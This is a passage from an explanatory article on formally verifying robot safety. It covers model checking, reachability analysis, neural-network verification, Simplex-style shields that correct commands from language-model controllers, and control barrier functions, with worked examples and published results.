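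Synthesis finds a correct rule by working backwards from the collision. In zone 1, a cart in the medium tier can slow down only to slow, so the person can force a collision. The same is true of a cart in the fast tier, so both states are lost. In zone 2, a fast cart can slow down only to medium, and if the gap shrinks, it enters a state already known to be lost. The fast state in zone 2 is therefore lost too. Another pass finds no more lost states, because a fast cart in zone 3 can slow to medium and still be safe in zone 2.

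| | Standing | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Zone 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Zone 2 | safe | safe | safe | lost |
| Zone 1 | safe | safe | lost | lost |

The controller may give any command that cannot lead to a lost state or a moving collision, so it may choose fast only in zone 4, medium in zones 3 and 4, and slow in zones 2 to 4. In zone 1 it must stop. The 13 safe states form an invariant, which the computer can find here without human help. A component that enforces such a table on another program is called a shield.

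The weak point is the table, which assumes that the cart changes speed instantly. A real cart with a braking power of 1 m/s² needs 0.3 seconds to stop from its slow tier. If a person is 5 cm away and walking towards it, the cart touches them while it is still moving. The game can allow for this by counting the cart as moving throughout any round in which it brakes to a stop. Each tier then needs one more zone, and with only four zones the cart may never choose fast. A model checker would not detect the problem on its own, because the first table is consistent.

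Model checkers can also handle requirements that unfold over time, which engineers write in temporal logic. This adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is in use and must visit the break room at least once. However, the table grows quickly with each added variable. If the hospital cart's table also recorded ten battery levels and twenty rooms, its 16 states would become 3,200.

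### A stop that comes "eventually"

*Safe-ROS* applies model checking within a complete robot, a four-wheeled vehicle that inspects a nuclear waste store. Unverified software plans the route, and a separate safety component monitors the laser scanner. The requirement was that the robot "must stop immediately" when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

The safety component is a very small program whose only rule is to send a stop command and record that the robot has stopped if an obstacle is too close. The developers checked it with a model checker, which explores all possible executions of the program. The tool can't express exact times, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually" in the property they checked. They proved that whenever the component has recorded "too close", it will at some point record "stopped", which would also be true of a program that waited an hour before braking.

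The property also refers only to the component's own records. The rule records "stopped" immediately after sending the command, so the proof would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The property doesn't include a braking distance either. Even if it reacts instantly, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is driving at about 0.3 m/s or less.

A second proof concerns the program that passes speed commands to the wheels. The developers rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. They proved that the output is zero whenever the safety component has requested a stop, and that otherwise commands pass through unchanged. The program on the robot is written in Python, and the proof doesn't cover the translation between Dafny and Python or the delivery of messages between programs.

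The developers filled some of these gaps with laboratory tests. They moved cones and barrels into the robot's way while it was driving, and it stopped each time it detected one within the limit. These tests are the only evidence about how quickly the robot stops. *Safe-ROS* therefore guarantees that the safety component has priority over the route planner, but not that the robot stops before contact. The developers suggest that later work could check timing by extracting the component's code and analysing it with a tool for real-time systems.

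### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works directly with continuous motion and doesn't need zones. The user supplies a set of starting states, the equations of motion, limits on all disturbances and a set of dangerous states. For each short time step, the tool then computes a larger set that contains every state the robot could reach. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the robot is safe for the whole period.

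Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall that is 1.33 m past a mark on the floor. The cart's front is between 0 and 0.1 m past the mark, and its speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. Bumps and slopes may speed it up or slow it down by at most 0.2 m/s². Will it stay clear of the wall for one second?

With steps of half a second, the calculation goes like this:

- **First step.** The speed can change by at most 0.1 m/s, so it stays between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. The cart moves between 0.4 and 0.6 m, which puts its front between 0.4 and 0.7 m.
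- **Second step.** The speed now stays between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s. The cart moves between 0.35 and 0.65 m, which puts its front between 0.75 and 1.35 m.

The last range includes the wall, so the answer is "unknown". The cart can get no further than 1.3 m, but the calculation overestimated the distance because it used the highest speed of each step for the whole step. Using steps of a quarter of a second doubles the number of steps but lowers the upper end of the range to 1.325 m, which proves that the cart stays clear of the wall.

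These errors add up, since each step starts from the enlarged result of the one before. The error also depends on the shape used to enclose the set. A box is easy to store, but it fits badly around a long, thin, slanted set, and the excess grows at every step. Tools such as CORA and JuliaReach therefore offer shapes that fit more closely but take longer to compute.

The calculation can also run backwards, starting from the dangerous states and finding all the states from which a disturbance could force the robot into danger, much as the lost states spread outwards from the collision in the zone game. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a forward set shows whether the robot is safe from one particular set of starting states, whereas a backward set shows which states are safe in general. For a cart that can only brake or drive straight on, the backward set contains every moving state in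 which the gap is smaller than *B*(*s*) from the stopping proof. For most robots, the backward set has no such simple formula, so the standard method computes it on a grid of points, and the number of points multiplies with every variable in the state.

A reachability result holds only for the values used to compute it. If the bumps are larger or the wall is closer than assumed, someone has to run the calculation again, whereas the KeYmaera X proofs only need new values for their symbols. A reachability result also covers only a limited period. A robot that has to stay safe indefinitely can repeat the calculation before every movement and include a safe fallback each time.

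### Neural networks and the ACAS Xu system

A neural network is a long formula with thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Nobody writes down the rule it follows, so there is no contract to start from and no obvious invariant. Verification tools instead check a narrow property: that the output satisfies a certain condition for every input within certain limits.

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. An early design looked up the best advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for the onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. The networks take continuous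 inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so even with only five possible actions, there are infinitely many situations in which a network might choose the wrong one.

Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, but the network is hard to verify because the number of possible combinations of positive and negative inputs to these units is 2^300, which has 91 digits.

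Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating with ranges and splitting into cases only when they have to. For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that the output of a tiny network never exceeds 1.2. The network has one input *x* between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier first estimates that the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit. It then splits on the sign of *x*. If *x* is zero or positive, the second unit is zero, and if *x* is negative, the first unit is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.2.

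In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that splits into cases only when necessary, and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. They proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another property required a network to repeat a previous advisory of weak left, or report no conflict, when the two aircraft were far apart in height. The tool found a counterexample in which the network did neither.

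Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, so they do not show whether an aircraft that follows the advice for a whole minute avoids the collision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the early networks together with the aircraft's motion. They found collisions even under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors and another aircraft that only flies straight.

To answer the larger question, a tool has to alternate between analyzing the network and analyzing the physics. It computes the range of commands the network could give, then the set of states those commands could lead to, and uses that set as the network's next input. Early tools enclosed each set in a box, and the extra space in the boxes soon became too large to prove anything. Later ones, such as Sherlock and newer versions of Verisig, replace the network with a polynomial and a margin of error, which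 preserves information about how the commands depend on the state. Manganaris and colleagues found that researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools that check networks on their own. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The teams had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final problems. The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon, again compared the tools' speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

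Some tools can now analyse networks that process images or sequences of data, as well as simple networks like those of ACAS Xu. But in 2026, Manganaris and colleagues described many verifiers as limited to shallow or moderately deep networks built from simple units such as ReLUs. Work on verifying transformers, the type of network behind language models, had only begun, though many of the most capable robot controllers use them.

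### The five methods compared

| Method | Example | What goes in | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving for hybrid systems | Mitsch and colleagues | Model of controller and physics, safety property, usually an invariant | Safety for all speeds and all times, with symbols for the limits | The program on the robot; whether the model is realistic |
| Proof about code | Täubig and colleagues | Source code with a contract for each function | Each proved function fulfils its contract | Unproved functions, rounding, running time, building the vehicle |
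| Model checking and synthesis | *Safe-ROS*; the zone game | Table of states or a small program, and a requirement | Every possible sequence of steps meets the requirement | Whether the table matches the motion; exact timing in some tools |
| Reachability analysis | The cart and the wall | Starting set, equations of motion, limits on disturbances | No dangerous state within a set time | What happens later; cases where the enlarged set touches danger |
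| Neural-network verification | ACAS Xu | Trained network, range of inputs, condition on the output | Every input in the range gives an acceptable output | The motion that follows, unless a reachability tool adds it |

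## Does the guarantee survive when a learned model chooses the action?

A robot can have a formal guarantee even when a large neural network chooses its actions, although verification tools cannot yet analyse the large networks that control many new robots. The stopping proof for the hospital cart covers three cases: the cart stands still, brakes, or drives in a tier whose test it has just passed. The proof does not depend on why an action was chosen, so it holds whether the choice comes from a neural network, a coin toss, or a person trying to hit someone. If the chooser always requests the fast tier, the cart drives fast while the nearest person is more than 5.92 m away and brakes otherwise.

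The guarantee survives in any robot with the kind of check that Krasowski and colleagues describe, which always leaves a verified next action. It holds even while a network is still learning and tries many bad actions, as long as only verified ones reach the motors. Engineers do have to trust the check, the fallback and the sensors that feed them, and make sure that no command can bypass the check.

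### An untrusted controller, a checker and a fallback

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces it to work by Lui Sha in 2001 and describes its later use in flight control and on spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous systems and update control software while it was running.

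A high-performance controller does the robot's job without any guarantee, a simple safe controller can take over, and a monitor decides which one is in control. The safe controller "deliberately sacrifices capability" so that engineers can analyse it (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). For example, the hospital cart's fallback delivers no medicine, but one line of algebra describes everything it does.

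The monitor checks the invariant or a stricter condition, so that it switches to the fallback while the fallback can still work. It can also switch back, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where the high-performance controller regains control once the robot is safe and stable.

The vocabulary varies between fields. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that roboticists use "runtime shielding" for changing or overriding single commands and "runtime assurance" for switching to a separate safe controller. In work on language models, a "supervisor" is often just a second model that criticises the first one's output without proving anything about it.

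### Hiding, replacing or moving an unsafe action

Suppose the hospital cart is standing 5 m from a person and its network ranks the fast tier highest, although that tier needs 5.92 m. A shield can keep the cart from using that tier in three ways.

*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. For example, a network might pick fast with a probability of 60%, medium with 30%, slow with 8% and standing still with 2%. If only fast is unsafe, the mask removes it and scales the others up to 75%, 20% and 5%.

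*Replacement* lets the network choose an action and then checks it. The fast tier fails the check, so the shield replaces it with either the fallback or a randomly chosen action that passes.

*Projection* also acts after the network chooses an action, but it substitutes the safe action closest to that choice. If the cart could drive at any speed from 0 to 2 m/s, projection would reduce a command of 2.0 m/s to about 1.75 m/s.

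Masking works best with short lists, because the shield normally checks every action on the list at every decision. Four tiers are easy to check, but the four-legged robot in *SafeTap* has 131,072 commands. Checking them one by one at 0.1 milliseconds each would take about 13 seconds, and the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. In a continuous range, the shield can't check actions one by one, so it needs a description of the whole safe set. Krasowski and colleagues propose a masking method for this case, but it requires the full range and its safe part to be boxes with the same centre. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible version called ray masking, which shrinks the range along straight lines towards a point inside the safe set.

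Projection suits continuous ranges because it needs a measure of distance between actions. A speed of 1.75 m/s is closer to 2.0 m/s than 1.0 m/s is, but there is no obvious way to say whether trotting is closer to walking or to galloping. Projection also tends to put the robot at the edge of what is safe. A cart that sets off at 1.75 m/s with a 5 m gap has no margin left, and it must brake at the next decision if the person has kept walking towards it. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave very few safe actions, and that small numerical errors sometimes left their projection calculation without a solution.

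Replacement works for both lists and ranges of actions, since the shield needs only one safe action to fall back on. It is also the method researchers use most. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simplified drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. None of the shielded learners broke a safety rule, while the unshielded ones still broke some after their performance had levelled off. Replacement earned the highest average reward on the drone task. Performance improved further when the learner lost points each time the shield intervened.

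This is one reason to train a network with its shield switched on. Walter and colleagues add that a network trained without a shield may learn to rely on unsafe actions and then fail at its task when a shield forbids them. In their three simulated control tasks, training with a shield worked at least as well as training without one.

### A language model commands a four-legged robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez use replacement to protect a simulated robot from a language model's mistakes. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates a person's instruction, such as "Trot slowly and turn left", into a 17-bit command, which the shield passes on or corrects. Another 20 bits describe the ground, the slope, the nearest obstacle, the wind, the battery and any recent disturbance. Since there are finitely many commands and descriptions, a program can compute the whole shield before the robot moves.

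The rules are short statements about these codes:

- On slippery ground, the speed level is at most 3.
- On slopes above level 8, the robot does not gallop.
- With the battery below level 2, it does not jump.
- After exceeding speed level 10, it slows to level 5 or below.
- After a disturbance, it eventually returns to a walk.

Some rules concern a sequence of events, so the shield needs memory. For example, it can force a stop when the robot has been slipping for several steps. The language model does not receive the formal rules and cannot bypass the shield.

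Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot: a light indoor model, a standard research model, a load carrier and one for rough terrain. They ran each version through 120 random scenarios of 1,000 commands, or 20 seconds of simulated time. In some tests, a second language model planned the robot's route instead of a person. In others, it also received written explanations of the shield's corrections.

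| Source of instructions | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner with explanations | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robot broke about one rule per scenario under human instructions. Each check took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available. In longer runs, the explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, but did not replace the need for the shield.

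Instructions that had nothing to do with walking, such as "Show us how nervous you are", led to 123 violations in 160 scenarios without the shield and none with it. The robot's average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 with the shield, which changed only about 7% of the commands in these scenarios. If the figures are speed levels, these changes could directly lower the average by only about one level, so most of the slowdown must have been indirect. The language model may have generated calmer movements once the robot was going slowly.

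The synthesis guarantees the zeros, so they mainly confirm that the shield's code works. The simulation also met the shield's assumptions. One is that the slope changes by at most two levels between steps, and the simulator never exceeded that limit. A real robot might exceed it by stepping off a kerb. Rodríguez and Sánchez are still working on tests with a physical robot, where sensor noise and ground contact will matter.

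### A small network that can be verified

A shield treats the network as a black box. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, instead divide the controller so that they can verify the part that makes the final choice. In their design, FEARL, a large model condenses what matters in the camera images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network takes this list and the readings from simple safety sensors, and picks one of three or four moves. The small network has only 64 units, in two layers of 32, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

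The verifier must check every possible summary, as well as every sensor reading within the stated limits. If the large model misclassifies a wall as a doorway, the verifier has already covered the resulting misleading summary. One indoor rule forbids turning left or driving forward when the laser scanner measures less than 20 cm on the left.

The verifier can certify only part of the range of inputs. A shield checks the robot's chosen move only when the input falls outside that part, and replaces the move if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested this in simulation with a dot in a square arena, a wheeled indoor robot and a four-legged outdoor robot. One indoor version used SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, as its large model.

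| Task | Inputs certified | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, four moves | 99.4% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, three moves | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor with SmolVLA, three moves | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four moves | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.74% |

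The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and it has to be done only once, before the robot is used.

The SmolVLA version's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one move in ninety. One possible explanation is the "safe dead end" described in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), a move that passes the check but leaves the network with no chance of completing the task safely. Their method compares a few candidate moves by the futures each leaves open. In six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original network's. The method makes accidents less likely but doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

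### A certificate with a small chance of error

FEARL's certificate is probabilistic, so it falls short of a strict formal guarantee, under which no certified input could lead to a forbidden move. The verifier divides the range of inputs into boxes and evaluates each box by testing a sample of points. Corsi and colleagues configured it to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs lead to a forbidden move.

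The 0.5% is also a share of all possible inputs, and a robot doesn't receive all inputs equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove that the violation rate is at most 0.5% multiplied by the certified share and by a factor for how unevenly the robot's inputs are spread. For the first indoor version, the limit is about 0.4% if inputs are spread evenly. If the robot receives some inputs more than about 250 times as often as it would under an even spread, the limit exceeds 100% and there is no guarantee. That could easily happen with a robot that follows a few regular routes, because each input consists of 23 numbers and most combinations never occur.

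The shield could avoid this problem by checking every move, including those in the certified part. The indoor rules only compare laser distances with 20 cm, which takes almost no time. The certificate is still useful because it shows before deployment how far the network depends on the shield, and it saves time when the checks are slow.

Even with every move checked, these rules have a gap. They forbid turning left or driving forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm on the left, and turning right or driving forward when one is within 20 cm on the right. Obstacles on both sides therefore rule out all three moves, and the list doesn't include stopping. The guarantee of Krasowski and colleagues requires a safe action in every state, so a robot with these rules needs a separate stop command.

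Corsi and colleagues also ran the indoor controller on a real wheeled robot in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. For this version, the verifier certified 77.1% of the inputs, at a lower confidence level of 97.6%. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs. In one failed run, the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position, but the robot still avoided the obstacles because the shield used only the laser scanner. The difference is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

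The real robot's software also optimistically entered the maximum distance of 3 m whenever the scanner received no valid reading in some direction. A surface that reflects too little laser light back, such as clear glass, could therefore count as open space. Under the worst-case reasoning used for the hospital cart, a missing reading would count as an obstacle.

### Learning the physics while the robot drives

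A shield that predicts motion needs a model of the physics, and for many robots nobody has an accurate one. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) replace the equations of motion with data. They record 600 steps of driving in an empty space, and their program uses this record to compute a reachable set for each plan. To cover situations between the recorded ones, it adds a margin based on how much the robot's response can change when its state or command changes slightly.

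The language model GPT-4o then proposes a few moves at a time. If the reachable set touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the moves. If it can't find a safe version in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The safety proof is again by induction. The robot starts at rest, and at every later step it has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one.

Hafez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a real model car. Checking three moves against three obstacles took 0.04 seconds, and checking ten moves against five obstacles took 0.22 seconds. The simulated robot had no collisions in these tests, and the car avoided the obstacles on the way to its goal.

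The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that random disturbances stay within known limits. It also assumes that the recording contains enough data to find a limit on how sharply the robot's response can change. This last assumption is hard to confirm because the program estimates the limit from the recording itself. If the response changes more sharply in a situation the recording doesn't cover, the margin may be too small.

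In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep the equations and learn only the unknown numbers in them. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, but its brakes may be weaker than their nominal strength. The limit on braking power is a symbol in the proof, as in the KeYmaera X proofs for wheeled robots, so the shield can start with a cautious value and improve it as the train collects measurements.

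The same method would help the hospital cart. Suppose its engineers know only that the brakes provide a deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s², so the medium tier needs 4.72 m. The cart then measures its braking deceleration 25 times and gets an average of 1.0 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² for each measurement. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the engineers can conclude that the true value is at least about 0.90 m/s², with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. This higher lower bound reduces the distance the medium tier needs to 2.85 m.

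Each such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers accept. When the budget runs out, the shield's limits stay fixed. A learner could still bias an estimate by using only the measurements that make the brakes look strong. To prevent this, the part of the program that selects which measurements to combine has no access to their values.

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields in simulations of trains, aircraft and a robot looking for a bridge at night. In the aircraft task, unshielded learners crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in later tests, while shielded ones never crashed. Learners with the adaptive shield scored 6.6, almost as high as the 6.7 scored without a shield, while those with a shield that couldn't learn scored 4.5. In the bridge task, the robot learned to cross the river only when it had the adaptive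 shield or no shield, and without a shield it often fell in.

### No violation of the rules and no harm

The rules for the hospital cart and the train come from proofs about motion. The rule that limits the four-legged robot to speed level 3 on slippery ground has no such proof. The shield guarantees that the robot never receives a command above level 3 there, but the robot could still fall at level 3.

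The zero violations in the tests don't show how often the shielded robot lost its balance. Under the odd instructions, Rodríguez and Sánchez counted an average of 26 instability events per robot version without the shield, but they give no corresponding number with it.

FEARL's outdoor rules leave a similar gap. Near the edge of the permitted area, they forbid driving forward only if the robot faces within 45 degrees of straight out. A robot that faces 50 degrees to one side can drive across the edge at an angle without breaking any rule. Indoors, the safety check uses 11 laser directions spaced 18 degrees apart. At 20 cm from the sensor, neighbouring directions are about 6 cm apart, so a thin chair leg can stand between them undetected.

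Engineers could correct these rules by adding directions or widening the forbidden angles. It is much harder to write a rule for a danger that the safety sensors can't measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup near the edge of a table. A laser measures the distance to the object, but not whether it is a cup or might fall.

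## Can tighter limits on action make a robot less safe or less useful?

Shields take actions away from robots, which slowed the four-legged robot in *SafeTap* and made some of the FEARL robots complete fewer tasks. Taking away the wrong action can also cause a collision. Suppose a hospital limits its cart's braking to 0.5 m/s² so that medicine trays don't slide. The cart is driving at 2.0 m/s toward a wall 3 m ahead. Braking at its full 1 m/s², it would stop after 2 m. With the limit it needs 4 m, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s.

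A lower speed limit does not have this drawback, because a slower cart needs less room to stop. A limit's effect on safety therefore depends on whether the robot needs the forbidden action to get out of danger.

### Control barrier functions

For robots with a range-bounded action space, engineers often work out which commands to forbid with a control barrier function. This is a formula *h* that gives each state *x* a number, which is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state at least one permitted command *u* satisfies

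*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*. A simple choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a constant. If *h* is a distance in metres and γ is 1 per second, *h* may shrink at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m, and not at all when it is zero, so the robot can approach the edge of the safe set but can't cross it.

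At each decision, a filter uses projection to replace any command that breaks the inequality with the closest one that satisfies it.

### Why the barrier must include the braking distance

The obvious choice for *h*, the distance *d* to the wall, works if the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot with inertia can't, and its current command has no immediate effect on how fast *d* shrinks. For example, a robot driving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. If a rule applies the brakes 0.5 m from the wall, the robot hits it at about 1.7 m/s. It would need brakes four times as strong to stop in time.

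The barrier therefore has to include the braking distance: *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. If the robot accelerates at *a*, then *ḣ* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). Full braking (*a* = −*b*) makes this zero, which satisfies the inequality anywhere in the safe set, so there is always a permitted command. For the robot at 2 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, the inequality gives these limits:

| Distance to wall | *h* | What the robot may do |
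|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | Accelerate at up to 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | Keep its speed |
| 3 m | 1 m | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 2 m | 0 m | Brake at 1 m/s² |

These figures assume that the controller reacts instantly. A real one also needs the reaction allowance from the stopping proof.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) adjusted a cruise controller's safety barrier to account for a limit on braking. The first barrier kept a car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, but sometimes required braking harder than passengers find comfortable. A second barrier limited braking to a quarter of gravity and added the extra stopping distance, so the car braked earlier. At 22 m/s behind a car doing 10 m/s, the first barrier requires a gap of about 40 m. If both cars can brake at a quarter of gravity, the second requires about 82 m.

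Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, simulated a robot among ten round obstacles to show how badly a safety rule can fail when it leaves out braking distance. The rule only checked that the robot would still be clear of the obstacles two time steps (0.02 seconds) later. At 1 m/s the robot needed 10 cm to stop, but the check covered only the next 2 cm. The robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed. With a barrier function and cautious settings for α, it never collided, while the least cautious settings led to collisions in 50% to 82% of trials. Kim notes that the collision-free trials don't prove the cautious settings safe. Such settings can also keep a robot from moving near obstacles when it could do so safely.

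### States from which the robot can still stay safe

A state is recoverable if some sequence of permitted commands keeps the robot safe from then on. For the robot and the wall, the recoverable states are those with *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

Halving the braking power doubles the robot's stopping distance at every speed, so some recoverable states become lost ones, as happened to the hospital cart 3 m from the wall. A barrier function gives a guarantee only if its safe set contains no lost states, and Kim criticises researchers who assume this without checking. Their theorems then show only that a robot is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

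For complicated robots, the recoverable states are hard to compute. Ames and colleagues describe a method that starts with a chosen escape manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. A program simulates the manoeuvre from the current state and sets *h* to the smallest safety margin along the way. For a cart braking towards a wall, this margin is the distance left when it stops, which is again *d* − *v*²/2*b*. The method is conservative because it treats a state as unrecoverable if the chosen manoeuvre fails, even if a different one would work.

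*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety system on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. As the safety margin shrank, the system gradually replaced the pilot's commands with those for an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position or g-force. The measured g-force did exceed its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay.

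A g-force limit protects the pilot but makes the aircraft's evasive turns wider. At 200 m/s, a level turn at 4 g has a radius of about 1.05 km, and one at 2 g has a radius of about 2.35 km. With a 2 g limit instead of a 4 g limit, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary would have to start turning about 1.3 km earlier.

Several obstacles can also impose conditions that no single command satisfies. Suppose a robot must brake at 0.6 m/s² or more to avoid a person in front, but accelerate at 0.2 m/s² or more to stay clear of a trolley behind. The best compromise is to brake at 0.2 m/s², which misses both targets by 0.4 m/s². *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this shortfall as a test, because a command that meets every condition exists only if the best compromise has no shortfall. Passive safety avoids the conflict because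 braking meets the condition for every obstacle.

When a filter finds no permitted command, the filter may be poorly tuned, or the robot may already be in a state from which no permitted command can keep it safe. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives an example in which retuning the filter helps only for a while, because the robot could not have stopped in time even with full braking from the start. In *Feasibility of Simultaneous Input-Output Constraints for Tracking*, Yoon, Hussain and Annaswamy (2026) derive exact conditions under which a class of linear systems can stay within both their safety limits and their command limits. Their design procedure first searches for better settings. If there are none, it loosens the command limits, because the system can be made safe only by allowing more forceful commands.

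### Comfort limits and collisions in simulated traffic

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured how comfort limits affect a learned driver's performance. They trained neural networks on 80,000 traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them on 10,000 others. In each scenario, a network controlled all the vehicles for 9.1 seconds. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate for each vehicle.

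The limits applied to acceleration and to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, both forwards and sideways. An "aggressive" profile allowed anything within the extremes of observed human driving, while a "normal" profile allowed only what seated passengers tolerate well. At every step, the simulator worked out which commands stayed within the limits and spread the 91 options over that range. The results are averages over three training runs:

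| Limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The network without limits performed well partly because it drove unrealistically. It exceeded the aggressive profile's limits in more than a quarter of its steps, and its jerk reached about 46 times the permitted value. The two profiles are fairer to compare because both stay within what human drivers do. Moving from the aggressive to the normal profile lowered goal completion by about 4 percentage points and raised the collision rate by more than a third. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute this to weaker emergency braking and acceleration.

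These networks had no shield, and the comfort limits applied even when a crash was imminent. A robot with a safe fallback could follow comfort limits in ordinary driving and keep its full braking power for emergencies. If hard braking would hurt a standing passenger or throw off a load, the limit also has to apply to the fallback, and the robot has to drive more slowly or keep a greater distance.

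### What coarse speed tiers cost

Coarse tiers can also hold a robot far below the speed that safety allows. Suppose the nearest person is 2.5 m from the hospital cart. The medium tier needs 2.62 m, so the cart has to use the slow tier, at 0.3 m/s. If it could choose any speed, it would solve

*v*²/2 + 1.8*v* + 0.32 = 2.5,

which is the stopping-distance formula with the cart's numbers filled in. The solution is about 0.96 m/s, more than three times as fast. If the gap stayed the same, ten metres of corridor would take 33 seconds in the slow tier and about 10 seconds at the higher speed.

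The robot loses the most speed just below the distance at which the next tier becomes available. An extra tier at 0.9 m/s would need a distance of 2.35 m and would recover most of the speed lost here.

A fixed list of steering commands can also become too coarse. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so at twice the speed a car can turn only about a quarter as sharply within the same limit. Most of the listed commands then exceed the limit, and clipping turns many of them into the same command. Rothenhäusler and colleagues avoided this by spreading the options over the permitted range at every step. This raised goal completion by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points compared with clipping. It did not always reduce collisions, since the clipped version collided slightly less often under the normal profile (2.12% against 2.27%).

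### Robots that stop for good

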